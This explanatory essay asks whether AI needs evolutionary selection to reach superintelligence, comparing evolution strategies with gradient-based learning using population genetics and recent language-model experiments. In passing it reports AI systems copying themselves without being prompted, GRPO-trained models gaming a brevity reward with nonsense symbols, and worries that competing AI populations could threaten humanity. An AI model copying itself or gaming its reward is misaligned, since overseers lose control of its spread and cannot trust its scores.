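# Does an AI need evolutionary selection to reach superintelligence, and is selection slower than learning?

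## What does the claim say, and what counts as evolution among AI systems?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve by learning, adjusting itself in response to data or experience while remaining the same system. AI systems can also improve through selection, in which someone makes many systems that differ slightly, keeps the ones that perform best and builds the next batch from those, as a plant breeder does with wheat. The large language models behind today's chatbots, which learn to produce text by predicting enormous amounts of it, owe most of their skill to learning. But many of these models exist, they differ, and developers copy some and abandon others. Some writers have asked whether this wider process amounts to evolution and how far it could go.

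One answer holds that a single learner eventually runs out of things it can learn, and that going further takes a slower process of variation and selection across many systems. The end point at issue is superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No one writer seems to have set out the whole view in one place. It contains three separate propositions:

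1. Populations of AI systems evolve faster than populations of living things.
2. Such populations improve more slowly than an individual learner does.
3. AI cannot reach superintelligence without evolution of this kind.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, breeding AI systems could easily be faster than breeding mice, slower than training one network, and of no use for reaching superintelligence.

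The comparison with biology dates back at least to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin. According to Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than natural ones because they would pass acquired traits directly to their offspring and innovate by design. Two texts come closest to the rest of the claim. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) argued that the information a learner starts with limits what it can learn efficiently, and that only slow evolutionary change or blind search can take it past those limits. *Limits to Learning*, a LessWrong forum post, argues from human history that no individual, human or artificial, can get far ahead of the surrounding culture, because new knowledge comes from many agents trying things and copying what works.

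### Variation, heredity, selection, generation

Evolution by natural selection does not need DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for it: the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks (2023) applied these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Suppose a developer has three coding models that pass 50, 60 and 70 per cent of a test. These differences are variation. The developer drops the weakest model, makes one copy of the middle one and makes two of the best. This is selection, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they perform. The test is the evaluator here, but a benchmark, a reward signal or a market can also be one. The copies score the same as their parents, which is heredity. One round of producing variants, testing them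 and copying the selected ones is a generation. In this example, the average score rises from 60 to about 66.7 per cent. If the copies' scores were unrelated to their parents', selecting the better models would not raise the average.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because nothing in it refers to genes, splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·Δz)/W

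Here z is the trait (the test score), w is the number of copies a variant leaves, W is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent's score and that of its copies. The first term measures how closely the number of copies a variant leaves is related to its score. In the example, this term is 6.7, and the second term is zero because the copies are exact. If the developer then trains every copy a little longer, so that each gains 2 points, the second term becomes 2 and the average reaches 68.7. Selection and learning can thus both raise the average in the same generation, so we can't tell from a rising average alone which of them caused the increase.

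If the developer copies the trained parameters, the numbers in a network that learning adjusts, the next generation keeps the extra 2 points. Biologists call inheritance Lamarckian when offspring receive what a parent learned during its life. A mouse's genes, by contrast, do not carry what the mouse learned about mazes.

AI models can inherit from other models without being exact copies of them. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, lists the ways in everyday use: fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data; distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one; merging, which averages the parameters of several models; and training on text that other models wrote. Hugging Face, a public repository, passed three million models by 2026, and by his account most descend in one of these ways from a few foundation models and form family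 trees. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) denies that heritable variation is naturally present in modern AI systems. That holds for a single trained model, which has no offspring and cannot produce any by itself. Gilestro's account applies to the collection of models together with the people who make them, which does vary and inherit.

Change across generations can also happen without selection. When a developer trains each model on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, rare items drop out by chance, which geneticists call drift. In Gilestro's simplest model, diversity (the chance that two random samples differ) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the sample size. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations.

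Raj uses "evolutionary" more broadly than any of this, to cover any change that an agent makes without calculating its benefit in advance and can judge only by trying it out. A single program that altered itself at random and kept the changes that helped would qualify, even without a population. His argument therefore supports the need for trial and error more directly than the need for many competing systems.

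### Learning inside one system

Individual learning occurs when a system improves from its own experience or training data, without being replaced. A chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions after each loss is learning in this sense.

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Suppose a network has one parameter, currently 2, whose ideal value is 3, and the error is the squared distance from the ideal, so it starts at 1. The slope of the error at 2 is −2, so raising the parameter lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the parameter against the slope by a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, which brings it to 2.2 and the error to 0.64. In a real network, gradient descent does this for billions of parameters at once.

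Selection can solve the same problem without knowing the slope. A programmer makes four copies with the parameter nudged at random to 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, scores each and keeps the copy with 2.2 because it scores best. An evolution strategy also perturbs the parameters at random and scores every version, but it then moves the search towards the better versions instead of keeping only the best one.

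The boundary between evolution and individual learning is not perfectly sharp. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) treats gradient descent in very large networks as a kind of variation and selection within one system. In the version of this idea in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), the random starting values of the parameters supply many variants, and training selects among them. But the same work points out that the cycle does not repeat, because ordinary training generates no new variation on what survived. Gradient descent therefore still counts as individual learning, since the claim is about generations of systems rather than a single round of selection within one network.

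### Four processes that share the name

Evolutionary algorithms are the most literal case. A program generates a population of candidate solutions, scores them, picks parents mostly from the better ones, mutates or recombines those parents, and repeats. The candidates can be networks, training settings or pieces of code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of Lo and Zhao's examples, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) modify their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that work. When each candidate is itself a learner, engineers call the slow process that chooses among learners the outer loop and the faster learning inside each one the inner loop.

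Developers follow a much less orderly process when they decide which models to build on. Their choices produced the family trees of models on Hugging Face. Nobody wrote a fitness function for the whole repository, and a model can have many descendants because it tops a leaderboard or because it is free and well documented.

Once AI systems are on sale, competition helps determine which ones survive. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft issued the browser's last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, is built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. That technology spread to a rival's product without anything resembling birth, which is why Hendrycks insists that heredity needs only similarity between successive versions.

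How Darwinian such competition is today is disputed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. A market for AI products falls somewhere between the two, because people choose the products but no single person sets the criterion. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but conceded that evolution did not cause this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators still lack a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough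 to need controls. Boudry's doubt seems fair for now, because self-copying is only one part of an ecosystem scenario, and we still lack evidence that some self-copying variants are displacing others.

The last of the four processes passes knowledge between agents and can leave the agents unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. By its account, which Lo and Zhao summarise, roughly 10,000 agents explored different approaches for about 88 hours, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. It was the ideas that varied and spread. The human counterpart is cultural evolution, the build-up of knowledge across many individuals by copying, changing and keeping what works. *Limits to Learning* counts it as a third regime of learning, beside biological evolution and the learning of a single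 brain, but denies that it is faster than a single brain's learning. On this view, cultural evolution is individual learning with copying added, and its advantage is that what people learn is no longer lost when they die.

Evidence about one of these processes is weak evidence about the others. We can't learn from the history of browsers whether an evolution strategy can train a network efficiently, and the slowness of an evolutionary algorithm implies little about how fast 10,000 agents exchanging lemmas would progress.

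### How fast and how far

The rate of improvement can be measured per generation or per year, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the time that passes, and he imagines AI generations that last well under a minute. If he is right, selection among AI systems could achieve no more per generation than selection among mice and still achieve far more per year. Comparisons with learning can also measure improvement per unit of data or computation. A method that finishes first because it runs on ten thousand machines may improve less per unit of computation.

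A process also has a ceiling, a level it cannot exceed. Suppose that a learner starts at zero on some test, gains 10 points a month and stalls at 60, while a population also starts at zero, gains 1 point a month and never stalls. The learner leads for five years, then falls behind permanently. Selection could therefore be both slower than learning and necessary for superintelligence, but showing that it is slow does not show that it is necessary. In Raj's example, the slow process supplies the starting point for the fast one. He estimates that an agent with the right starting information could learn as much in 25 years as a human does, but that an evolutionary search for that information would take about 170 million years.

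To explain why selection would have the higher ceiling, Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* gives two examples of processes that don't seem to stall as the search space grows: biological evolution and the scientific community. It also notes that nobody completely understands how this works in evolution.

Lo and Zhao's result points the other way. They model a population whose environment has just changed, so that only some members already behave in the best way for the new conditions. With selection alone, the long-run rate at which the population closes the gap to the best behavior does not depend on how rare these well-adapted members are at the start. However, the number of generations needed to close a given part of the gap grows without limit as they get rarer. If there are none, the population never adapts, because selection can only multiply what already exists and the model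 leaves out mutation. When members can learn and pass on what they learned, the population adapts even if no member was well adapted at the start. This finding depends on the generous assumption that learners always move in the right direction, and Raj doubts that a real learner can do that in unknown territory.

### What "necessary" can mean

Writers who call evolution necessary for advanced AI mean quite different things by it.

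If selection were logically required, no possible system could reach superintelligence any other way. Only a proof could establish that, and one coherent counterexample would refute it. Raj comes closest to claiming it, since he allows no exceptions apart from blind search, but he presents his principles as hypotheses. He ends by asking whether they might follow from P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

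Something can also be required in practice, because the alternatives take too much time or too many resources. *Limits to Learning* makes this kind of claim when it says it is "virtually impossible" for an individual to gather enough experience to far outstrip its culture. Evidence about the time and resources needed is relevant to this claim, and a faster or less resource-intensive way to gain experience could overturn it.

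*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* argues that because evolution produced intelligence in nature, AI researchers should try to replicate the process. That history is decent evidence that selection can produce intelligence, given enough time and organisms, but it doesn't show whether anything else can.

Hendrycks defends a different claim, that selection among AI systems will be hard to avoid wherever they vary, inherit traits and compete. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition. Even if market selection turned out to be inescapable, it could contribute nothing to intelligence or favor some other trait.

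### One system or many

The definition of superintelligence allows for groups, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude them. People already credit discoveries to laboratories, and if thousands of agents together did intellectual work beyond any human institution, it would be odd not to call them superintelligent because no single agent could do it alone. *Limits to Learning* itself holds that an individual AI cannot threaten humanity's existence but that a group of them very much could.

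Accepting this does not settle whether selection is needed. Ten thousand identical copies of a model that divide a job between them form a group, but there is no selection among them because they don't vary and nobody copies one more than another. Selection also doesn't need many machines. Raj defines an agent as a program and allows it unlimited memory, so one of his agents could simulate an entire population, breed it and discard the failures. To an outside observer, it would look like a single system learning.

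## Is selection slower than individual learning?

Suppose a programmer makes eight altered copies of a network, tests them and keeps only the best. The test results affect the next generation only by determining which copy is kept. Singling out one copy among eight takes three yes-or-no answers, so this generation conveys at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, however large the network is. Doubling the number of copies tested adds only one bit, so picking the best of 16 conveys at most 4 bits, and the best of a million about 20.

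Gradient descent gets far more information from each test than selection does, because it computes a separate change for every parameter. In a network with seven billion parameters, it computes seven billion changes at each step.

A gradient can't contain more information about the task than the data it is computed from. When a language model learns from text, every word is a correct answer to compare with the model's prediction. When the same model attempts a maths problem and gets only a pass or a fail, the result conveys at most one bit, whether gradient descent or selection uses it. Gradient descent should therefore beat selection by a wide margin on text, but by much less when the only feedback is pass or fail.

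### What it costs to spread a variant

Population geneticists reached a similar figure long before anyone bred neural networks. In 1957, J. B. S. Haldane asked how much growth a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. A blog post on the mathematics of selection, Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, derives his answer in a few lines. Let p be the share of the population that carries the better variant, and let each carrier leave 1 + s offspring for every one that a non-carrier leaves. In each generation, the population falls short of its best possible growth by about s(1 − p), because a share 1 − p still lacks the variant. Meanwhile, p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the loss by the rise and adding up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives the total cost:

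C = ∫ s(1 − p) / [sp(1 − p)] dp = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀

The total amount of selection required to spread a variant does not depend on its advantage s, because a larger advantage requires more selection per generation but takes fewer generations. Whatever its advantage, a variant that starts as one copy in a million requires 13.8 nats, or 20 bits, the same as picking the best of a million. A larger advantage does make the variant spread faster. With a 1 per cent advantage, it needs about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to all but one in a million. With a 10 per cent advantage, it needs about 290.

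The formula is exact only in the simplest genetic models, and Fruit of Preterition notes that sexual reproduction and dominance add correction factors. It also measures lost growth, which matters less to a software company than to an animal population because a developer can delete seven models and copy the eighth onto every machine on the same day. But selection in AI still has to supply more bits of information the rarer the right variant is at the start.

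Chance limits selection further, because some good variants in a finite population leave few copies through bad luck. This noise limits the information a population can gain through selection to roughly ½ ln(1 + N·V) nats per generation, where N is the effective population size and V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness. If V is 0.01, a population of 10,000 can gain about 2.3 nats per generation and a population of a million about 4.6, so making the population a hundred times larger only doubles the rate. In the population of 10,000, a variant that starts as a single copy needs 9.2 nats to take over, so at best one new variant can do so every four generations.

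These limits assume that offspring inherit all their genes from one parent. In his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, David MacKay showed that the limits are much higher when offspring mix the genes of two parents. In his model, a genome has G genes, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but it can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination.

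The difference arises because recombination lets one child inherit good mutations from two lineages that could otherwise only compete. Selection can then work on many genes at once. Suppose there are a million genes and half the population has the right version of each, independently of the others. The number of right genes then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 500, and keeping the half of the population with the most right genes raises the average by about 400 in one generation.

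Even so, the square root of seven billion is only about 84,000. MacKay's result also depends on each gene contributing to fitness independently of the others. Parameters from two unrelated networks don't combine this way, but small changes to the same network nearly do.

### What selection cannot learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared evolution with learning more directly. In his 2006 model of evolvability, an organism is a rule that picks an action for every situation, and an ideal rule picks the best action for each. The organism's performance is the share of situations in which it agrees with the ideal rule minus the share in which it disagrees. Each generation tests a limited number of mutants on a limited number of random situations. If any mutants beat the current rule by more than a set margin, a random one of them replaces it. If none does, the next rule is a random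 pick from the variants that perform about as well as the current rule, including the current rule itself.

Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal rule from any starting point. The numbers of mutants, tests and generations it needs must also grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

Evolution in this sense is a restricted form of learning because it uses only total scores, while a learner can look at single examples and check the right answer to each. Every evolvable rule is therefore also "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable, which means that a learner can, with high probability, find a nearly right rule using a reasonable amount of data and computation. Some PAC-learnable rules, however, are not evolvable.

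Parity is the classic case in which selection is slower than learning. A panel has 40 switches and a lamp that lights up when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. Any wrong guess about the group, even one that is wrong about a single switch, matches the lamp for exactly half of all switch settings, which is no better than chance. Selection therefore can't favor one mutant over another until one has the exact group, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible groups. A learner that records switch settings and whether the lamp was on for each can treat each record as an equation and solve for the group. About 50 records are nearly always enough.

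Valiant's evolutionary process can find simpler rules such as conjunctions ("flee if it is large and moving and close"), at least when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

The parity result shows that the best learning algorithms can do things that selection can't. It is less informative about gradient descent, which also does badly on large parity problems for much the same reason as selection: a small change to a wrong guess barely changes the error. Selection's main disadvantage compared with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, is that it needs more computation.

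### Estimating a gradient from random changes

An evolution strategy gets more out of a generation than picking a winner does, because it uses every member's score. Let θ stand for the network's d parameters. The programmer draws N random perturbations ε₁ to ε_N, each a list of d numbers, multiplies them by a small scale σ, and scores each altered network with the function f. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard estimate of the gradient:

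gradient ≈ (1/σN) · Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The strategy then moves θ a small step in that direction. In the one-parameter network from earlier, the parameter is 2 and its ideal value is 3. If the score is minus the squared distance from the ideal, changes of +0.1 and −0.1 score −0.81 and −1.21. The formula gives (−0.81 + 1.21)/(0.1 × 2) = 2, exactly the slope of the score at the current parameter value.

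Two tests are enough here because there is only one parameter. In a large network, nearly all of a random perturbation points in irrelevant directions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out how bad this gets for a common version of the method, which rescales the scores in each generation to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If α is the step size and the score changes linearly near θ, an average update contains

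- movement along the gradient: α
- movement at right angles to it: α√((d − 1)/N)

Each perturbation has one component along the gradient and d − 1 components at right angles to it, where d is the number of parameters. Averaging preserves the component along the gradient because perturbations that point more in that direction score better and get more weight. The other components are random and partly cancel, so they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size, N. With seven billion parameters and a population of 30, the network moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit along the gradient. Making the two equal would take a population of about seven billion.

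Gradient descent takes much less computation. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) estimate in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Computing the full gradient on a batch of data therefore takes about as much work as testing three members of the population.

### Why the noise can be harmless

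These figures suggest that evolution strategies should be hopeless for language models, yet experimenters have made them work with 30 members. The explanation is that sideways movement does damage only where the score curves downwards. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, leaving aside some smaller corrections, the expected improvement from one update is

α‖g‖ − (α²/2N) · tr(Q)

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the score and tr(Q) is its total curvature over all directions. A direction in which the score is flat adds nothing to tr(Q), so the network can drift along it for free. If only ten of the seven billion directions affected the score, the movement that mattered at right angles to the gradient would be √(9/30), or about 0.55 times the useful movement. That is quite tolerable.

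Language models do seem to be like this after their main training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning works about as well when it can adjust only a small number of combinations of parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) collects later evidence, including a result by Morris and colleagues that changing just 13 parameters can teach a model to reason about maths problems.

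Hoy and colleagues tested whether the parameters drift at random, as they should if nearly all directions are flat. After T updates, random drift should leave them √(α²Td/N) from their starting point, where α is the step size, d is the number of parameters and N is the population size. For a model with 4.02 billion parameters, a step size of 0.00075 and a population of 30, the expected distance after 100 updates is about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. Gradient-based training on the same task moved the model by only 1.00 and reached almost the same accuracy.

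Dailey and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train Qwen 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. Partway through training, all 30 offspring in nearly every generation scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. A flat landscape also helps to explain this paradox, which the paper's title refers to.

The perturbations are random vectors in billions of dimensions, so they all have almost the same length. Curvature therefore lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the differences between the scores still show which directions are better. Averaging then removes most of the sideways movement that made each offspring bad. Smaller perturbations produced some offspring that beat the parent, but training was slower because small amounts of noise in the scores hid the differences.

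A breeder who kept the parent until an offspring beat it would have stopped improving at this point. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than when they averaged all 30. An evolution strategy may not count as selection, since it copies none of the variants and makes the next parent a weighted blend of them. This is more like a noisy gradient step than breeding, so its results are best read as a generous estimate of what plain selection could do.

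*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same geometry. It calls direct evolution strategies ineffective and unstable for large language models because nearly every perturbation is almost at right angles to the useful direction, and the useless movement accumulates. It proposes searching only a small space built from descent directions, along which the loss is known to fall. The claim that direct evolution strategies are ineffective is hard to reconcile with the experiments, several of which match gradient-based training, but there is more evidence that they are unstable.

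### Head-to-head experiments

The modern comparison began in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. The networks had a few million parameters and started from random values. They compared this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards, and uses gradient descent to make the rewarded actions more likely. On most Atari games, the evolution strategy matched a standard reinforcement learning method but needed three to ten times as much data. It still finished much sooner because its tests could run on hundreds of processors at once. Later papers disagree about how large the populations were. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) put the number at 10,000 in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, while Sarkar and colleagues put it at no more than 1,440.

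Qiu and colleagues then applied the method to seven language models with half a billion to eight billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The models were trained on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the method with two forms of reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and gradient descent makes the above-average ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) typically uses a second network to predict the reward. Every method got the same total number of attempts at training questions.

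The evolution strategy outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models. It raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. In most cases, it needed less than a fifth as many attempts to match their performance. That would mean selection needed less data than gradient-based learning, whereas in 2017 it had needed more.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and got a very different result. They used the same evolution-strategy code, 200 training examples per task and matched numbers of attempts. The table gives accuracy on Countdown in per cent. Its GRPO figures for the earlier experiment are from the better of the two GRPO versions.

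| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both experiments, while GRPO's score rose from 14.8 in Qiu and colleagues' experiment to 56.4 in Abdi and colleagues' later one. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Qiu and colleagues reported a test score at the end of training, while Abdi and colleagues reported the best validation score during training. But that difference seems too small to explain GRPO's improvement. More likely, GRPO was poorly set up in the earlier experiment, even though Qiu and colleagues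 tried four settings for each model.

Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of maths problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons overall. They describe the gaps as 3 to 4 points, which is about right for most of them but leaves out the 22-point gap on Countdown with the Llama model.

Hoy and colleagues used a newer four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, and four tasks, again with 200 training examples each. After 300 generations, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four:

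| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 generations | Evolution strategy, 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 generations of the evolution strategy took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 generations took 11 times as much. The gap in data was larger. One hundred generations with 30 members and 200 questions produce 600,000 answers, while GRPO used about 40,000. The evolution strategy thus needed roughly 15 times as many answers to do about as well as GRPO, and 45 times as many to beat it on every task. It makes up some of this difference by skipping the backward pass, which reduces the computation per answer.

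The evolved models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* and the Berkeley replication had at least as many attempts as the models they were compared with, so these two experiments are the fairest test of data efficiency. Their results disagree, and the replication looks more trustworthy because its GRPO runs improved the same starting models much more than the original's did. Selection is probably somewhat less data-efficient than a well-tuned gradient method for fine-tuning a trained model on pass-or-fail rewards, but the difference is much smaller than you would expect from the number of parameters.

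Another comparison, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), found only small differences in how the methods change a model. On average across four tests that it had not trained on, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 42.9 per cent of questions right with a single attempt at each. The evolution strategy raised this to 44.0 per cent and GRPO to 45.6. With 32 attempts per question, the original model found a right answer 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 after the evolution strategy and 89.0 after GRPO. Applying the evolution strategy first and GRPO second gave 89.9, but gaps this small may be noise.

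Small populations are also a problem when rewards are only pass or fail. If all the altered models pass and fail the same questions, their scores are equal and the generation gives no information about which changes helped. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes measuring before training how often scores tie, and using the result to calculate a minimum population. For example, if both models in a pair score the same 90 per cent of the time, 29 pairs are needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one pair differs. Adjusting the step size doesn't help if the population is below the minimum.

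### What the drift costs

The sideways movement is harmless only if the flat directions are flat for everything the model should be able to do. A direction that has no effect on Countdown may still matter for general knowledge. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The evolution strategy made nearly all its Countdown gains within about 200 updates. After that, the Countdown score levelled off while the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

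Hoy and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They trained a model on four tasks in a row, for 100 generations each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Qiu and colleagues had reported the reverse. When they rewarded a model for short answers, the evolution strategy changed its behavior less than GRPO did, and GRPO sometimes cheated by producing nonsense symbols. But they trained on just two questions, and Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy lost this advantage when models were trained on several tasks in sequence.

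A method that forgets old skills while learning new ones is slower than you would judge from its score on the new task alone, because it must also spend time repairing the old skills. A bigger population would reduce the drift, but only in proportion to the square root of its size, so halving the drift takes four times as many tests.

### Starting from nothing

All of these language-model experiments began with a model that gradient descent had already trained on enormous amounts of text. That training may well have produced the flat directions that make small populations workable, as *Neural Thickets* suggests. The results therefore show that selection can continue training such a model, but not that it could have done the initial training.

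There is less evidence from networks that start from random values. Dailey and colleagues trained a 60,000-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits, using a population of 16, and it improved in the same way as the language models. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained a digit-recognition network with about three million parameters, which came close to gradient descent only with very large populations.

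Sarkar and colleagues went furthest, training a language model from scratch. It was a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, and it calculated only in whole numbers. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The best result was 3.40 bits per byte of test text, where lower is better. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 3.58 after training by gradient descent.

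The two networks had different designs, so we can't tell how much of selection's better score comes from the training method. Both scores are also weak, since a model that gives every byte equal probability needs 8 bits per byte and large language models need less than one. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch requires large populations, which fits the earlier point about information. Gradient descent can directly use the right answer in every byte of text, while an evolution strategy reduces thousands of those answers to one score per member of the population.

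Qiu and colleagues nonetheless suggest that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence". They reason that supervised learning relies on humans to demonstrate each step, which would be hard for abilities beyond our own, whereas an evolution strategy needs only a score for the final result. The premise is plausible, but it supports learning from outcomes in general, which gradient-based reinforcement learning already does. In their own experiment, two such methods, PPO and GRPO, also learned from only the final result.

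### When selection finishes first

Selection can need more data than individual learning and still finish sooner, because all the members of a generation can be tested at the same time. In the comparison by Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy ran 100 generations in sequence, while GRPO took 80 steps. With enough machines, the 6,000 answers in each generation could be produced in parallel, and the two methods might take about equally long despite the 15-fold difference in data.

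Evolution strategies also need very little communication between machines. When many machines share gradient descent, they must combine their gradients, and each gradient contains a number for every parameter. In an evolution strategy, each machine can send a single score. The other machines already know the seed of its random number generator, so they can rebuild its perturbation and make the same update themselves.

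The obstacle used to be that every member of the population needed its own perturbed copy of the network. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, reduces the work by building each perturbation of a matrix from two thin matrices of random numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation has about 16.8 million random numbers, and the thinnest version of EGGROLL needs 8,192. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster and brought it to as much as 91 per cent of the speed of running the model without training it.

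Even this drastic shortcut hardly makes the gradient estimate noisier. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that it adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at that matrix size, assuming that the score is locally linear. They also introduced a version that tests each direction once instead of twice. Given the same running time, this version did better in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and never significantly worse.

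Gradient descent also runs on thousands of machines, so parallel hardware alone doesn't determine which method is faster. Delayed rewards further favor selection. In reinforcement learning, a language model picks each word partly at random, so a thousand-word answer contains a thousand random choices but gets a single reward at the end, and it is hard to tell which choices led to it. An evolution strategy makes all its random choices before the answer begins, when it perturbs the parameters. The altered model can then answer without any randomness, so a longer answer adds no further noise from random choices.

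But the noise now depends on the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues cite an analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), who found that the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when exploring by changing parameters, and with the fourth power of the task's length when exploring by changing actions. This would favor selection for small networks with long tasks, and gradient-based methods for large networks with short ones. Language models have done better under selection than the analysis predicts, probably because so few directions of change in their parameters affect performance much.

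Selection also works where there is no gradient. Gradient descent needs the error to change smoothly as the parameters change, so it fails if the network uses only whole numbers, as the one built by Sarkar and colleagues does, or if the thing being varied is a piece of code. An evolution strategy needs only a score. In such cases, the alternatives to selection are other kinds of trial and error, not ordinary gradient descent.

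### Population-based training

Developers can combine selection with individual learning, as Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind did in 2017 with population-based training. Suppose a developer uses gradient descent to train 20 networks in parallel, each with a different learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Every few thousand steps, the developer compares the networks' scores and replaces the parameters and learning rates of the worst four with those of the best four. The developer then changes each copied learning rate a little, say by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, and all 20 networks continue training.

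Gradient descent is the inner loop here and selection is the outer loop. Inheritance is Lamarckian because the copies keep everything the better networks have learned so far. The learning rate can also adapt to changing conditions during training.

Gradient descent sets a network's parameters and selection chooses a few training settings, which matches how much information each process can provide. Picking the best of 20 networks yields about 4.3 bits. That is far too little to set billions of parameters, but it is enough to choose between a handful of learning rates, for which gradient descent has no convenient slope to follow. Selection can also choose other settings that a developer would otherwise have to guess, such as how strongly to reward exploration.

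The method uses as much computation as training 20 networks, and the developer usually keeps only one. This is well worth it for a developer who would have trained 20 networks anyway to find good settings, since the search takes no longer than a single training run. If the developer already knows good settings, most of that computation is wasted.

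## Would AI populations evolve faster than living ones?

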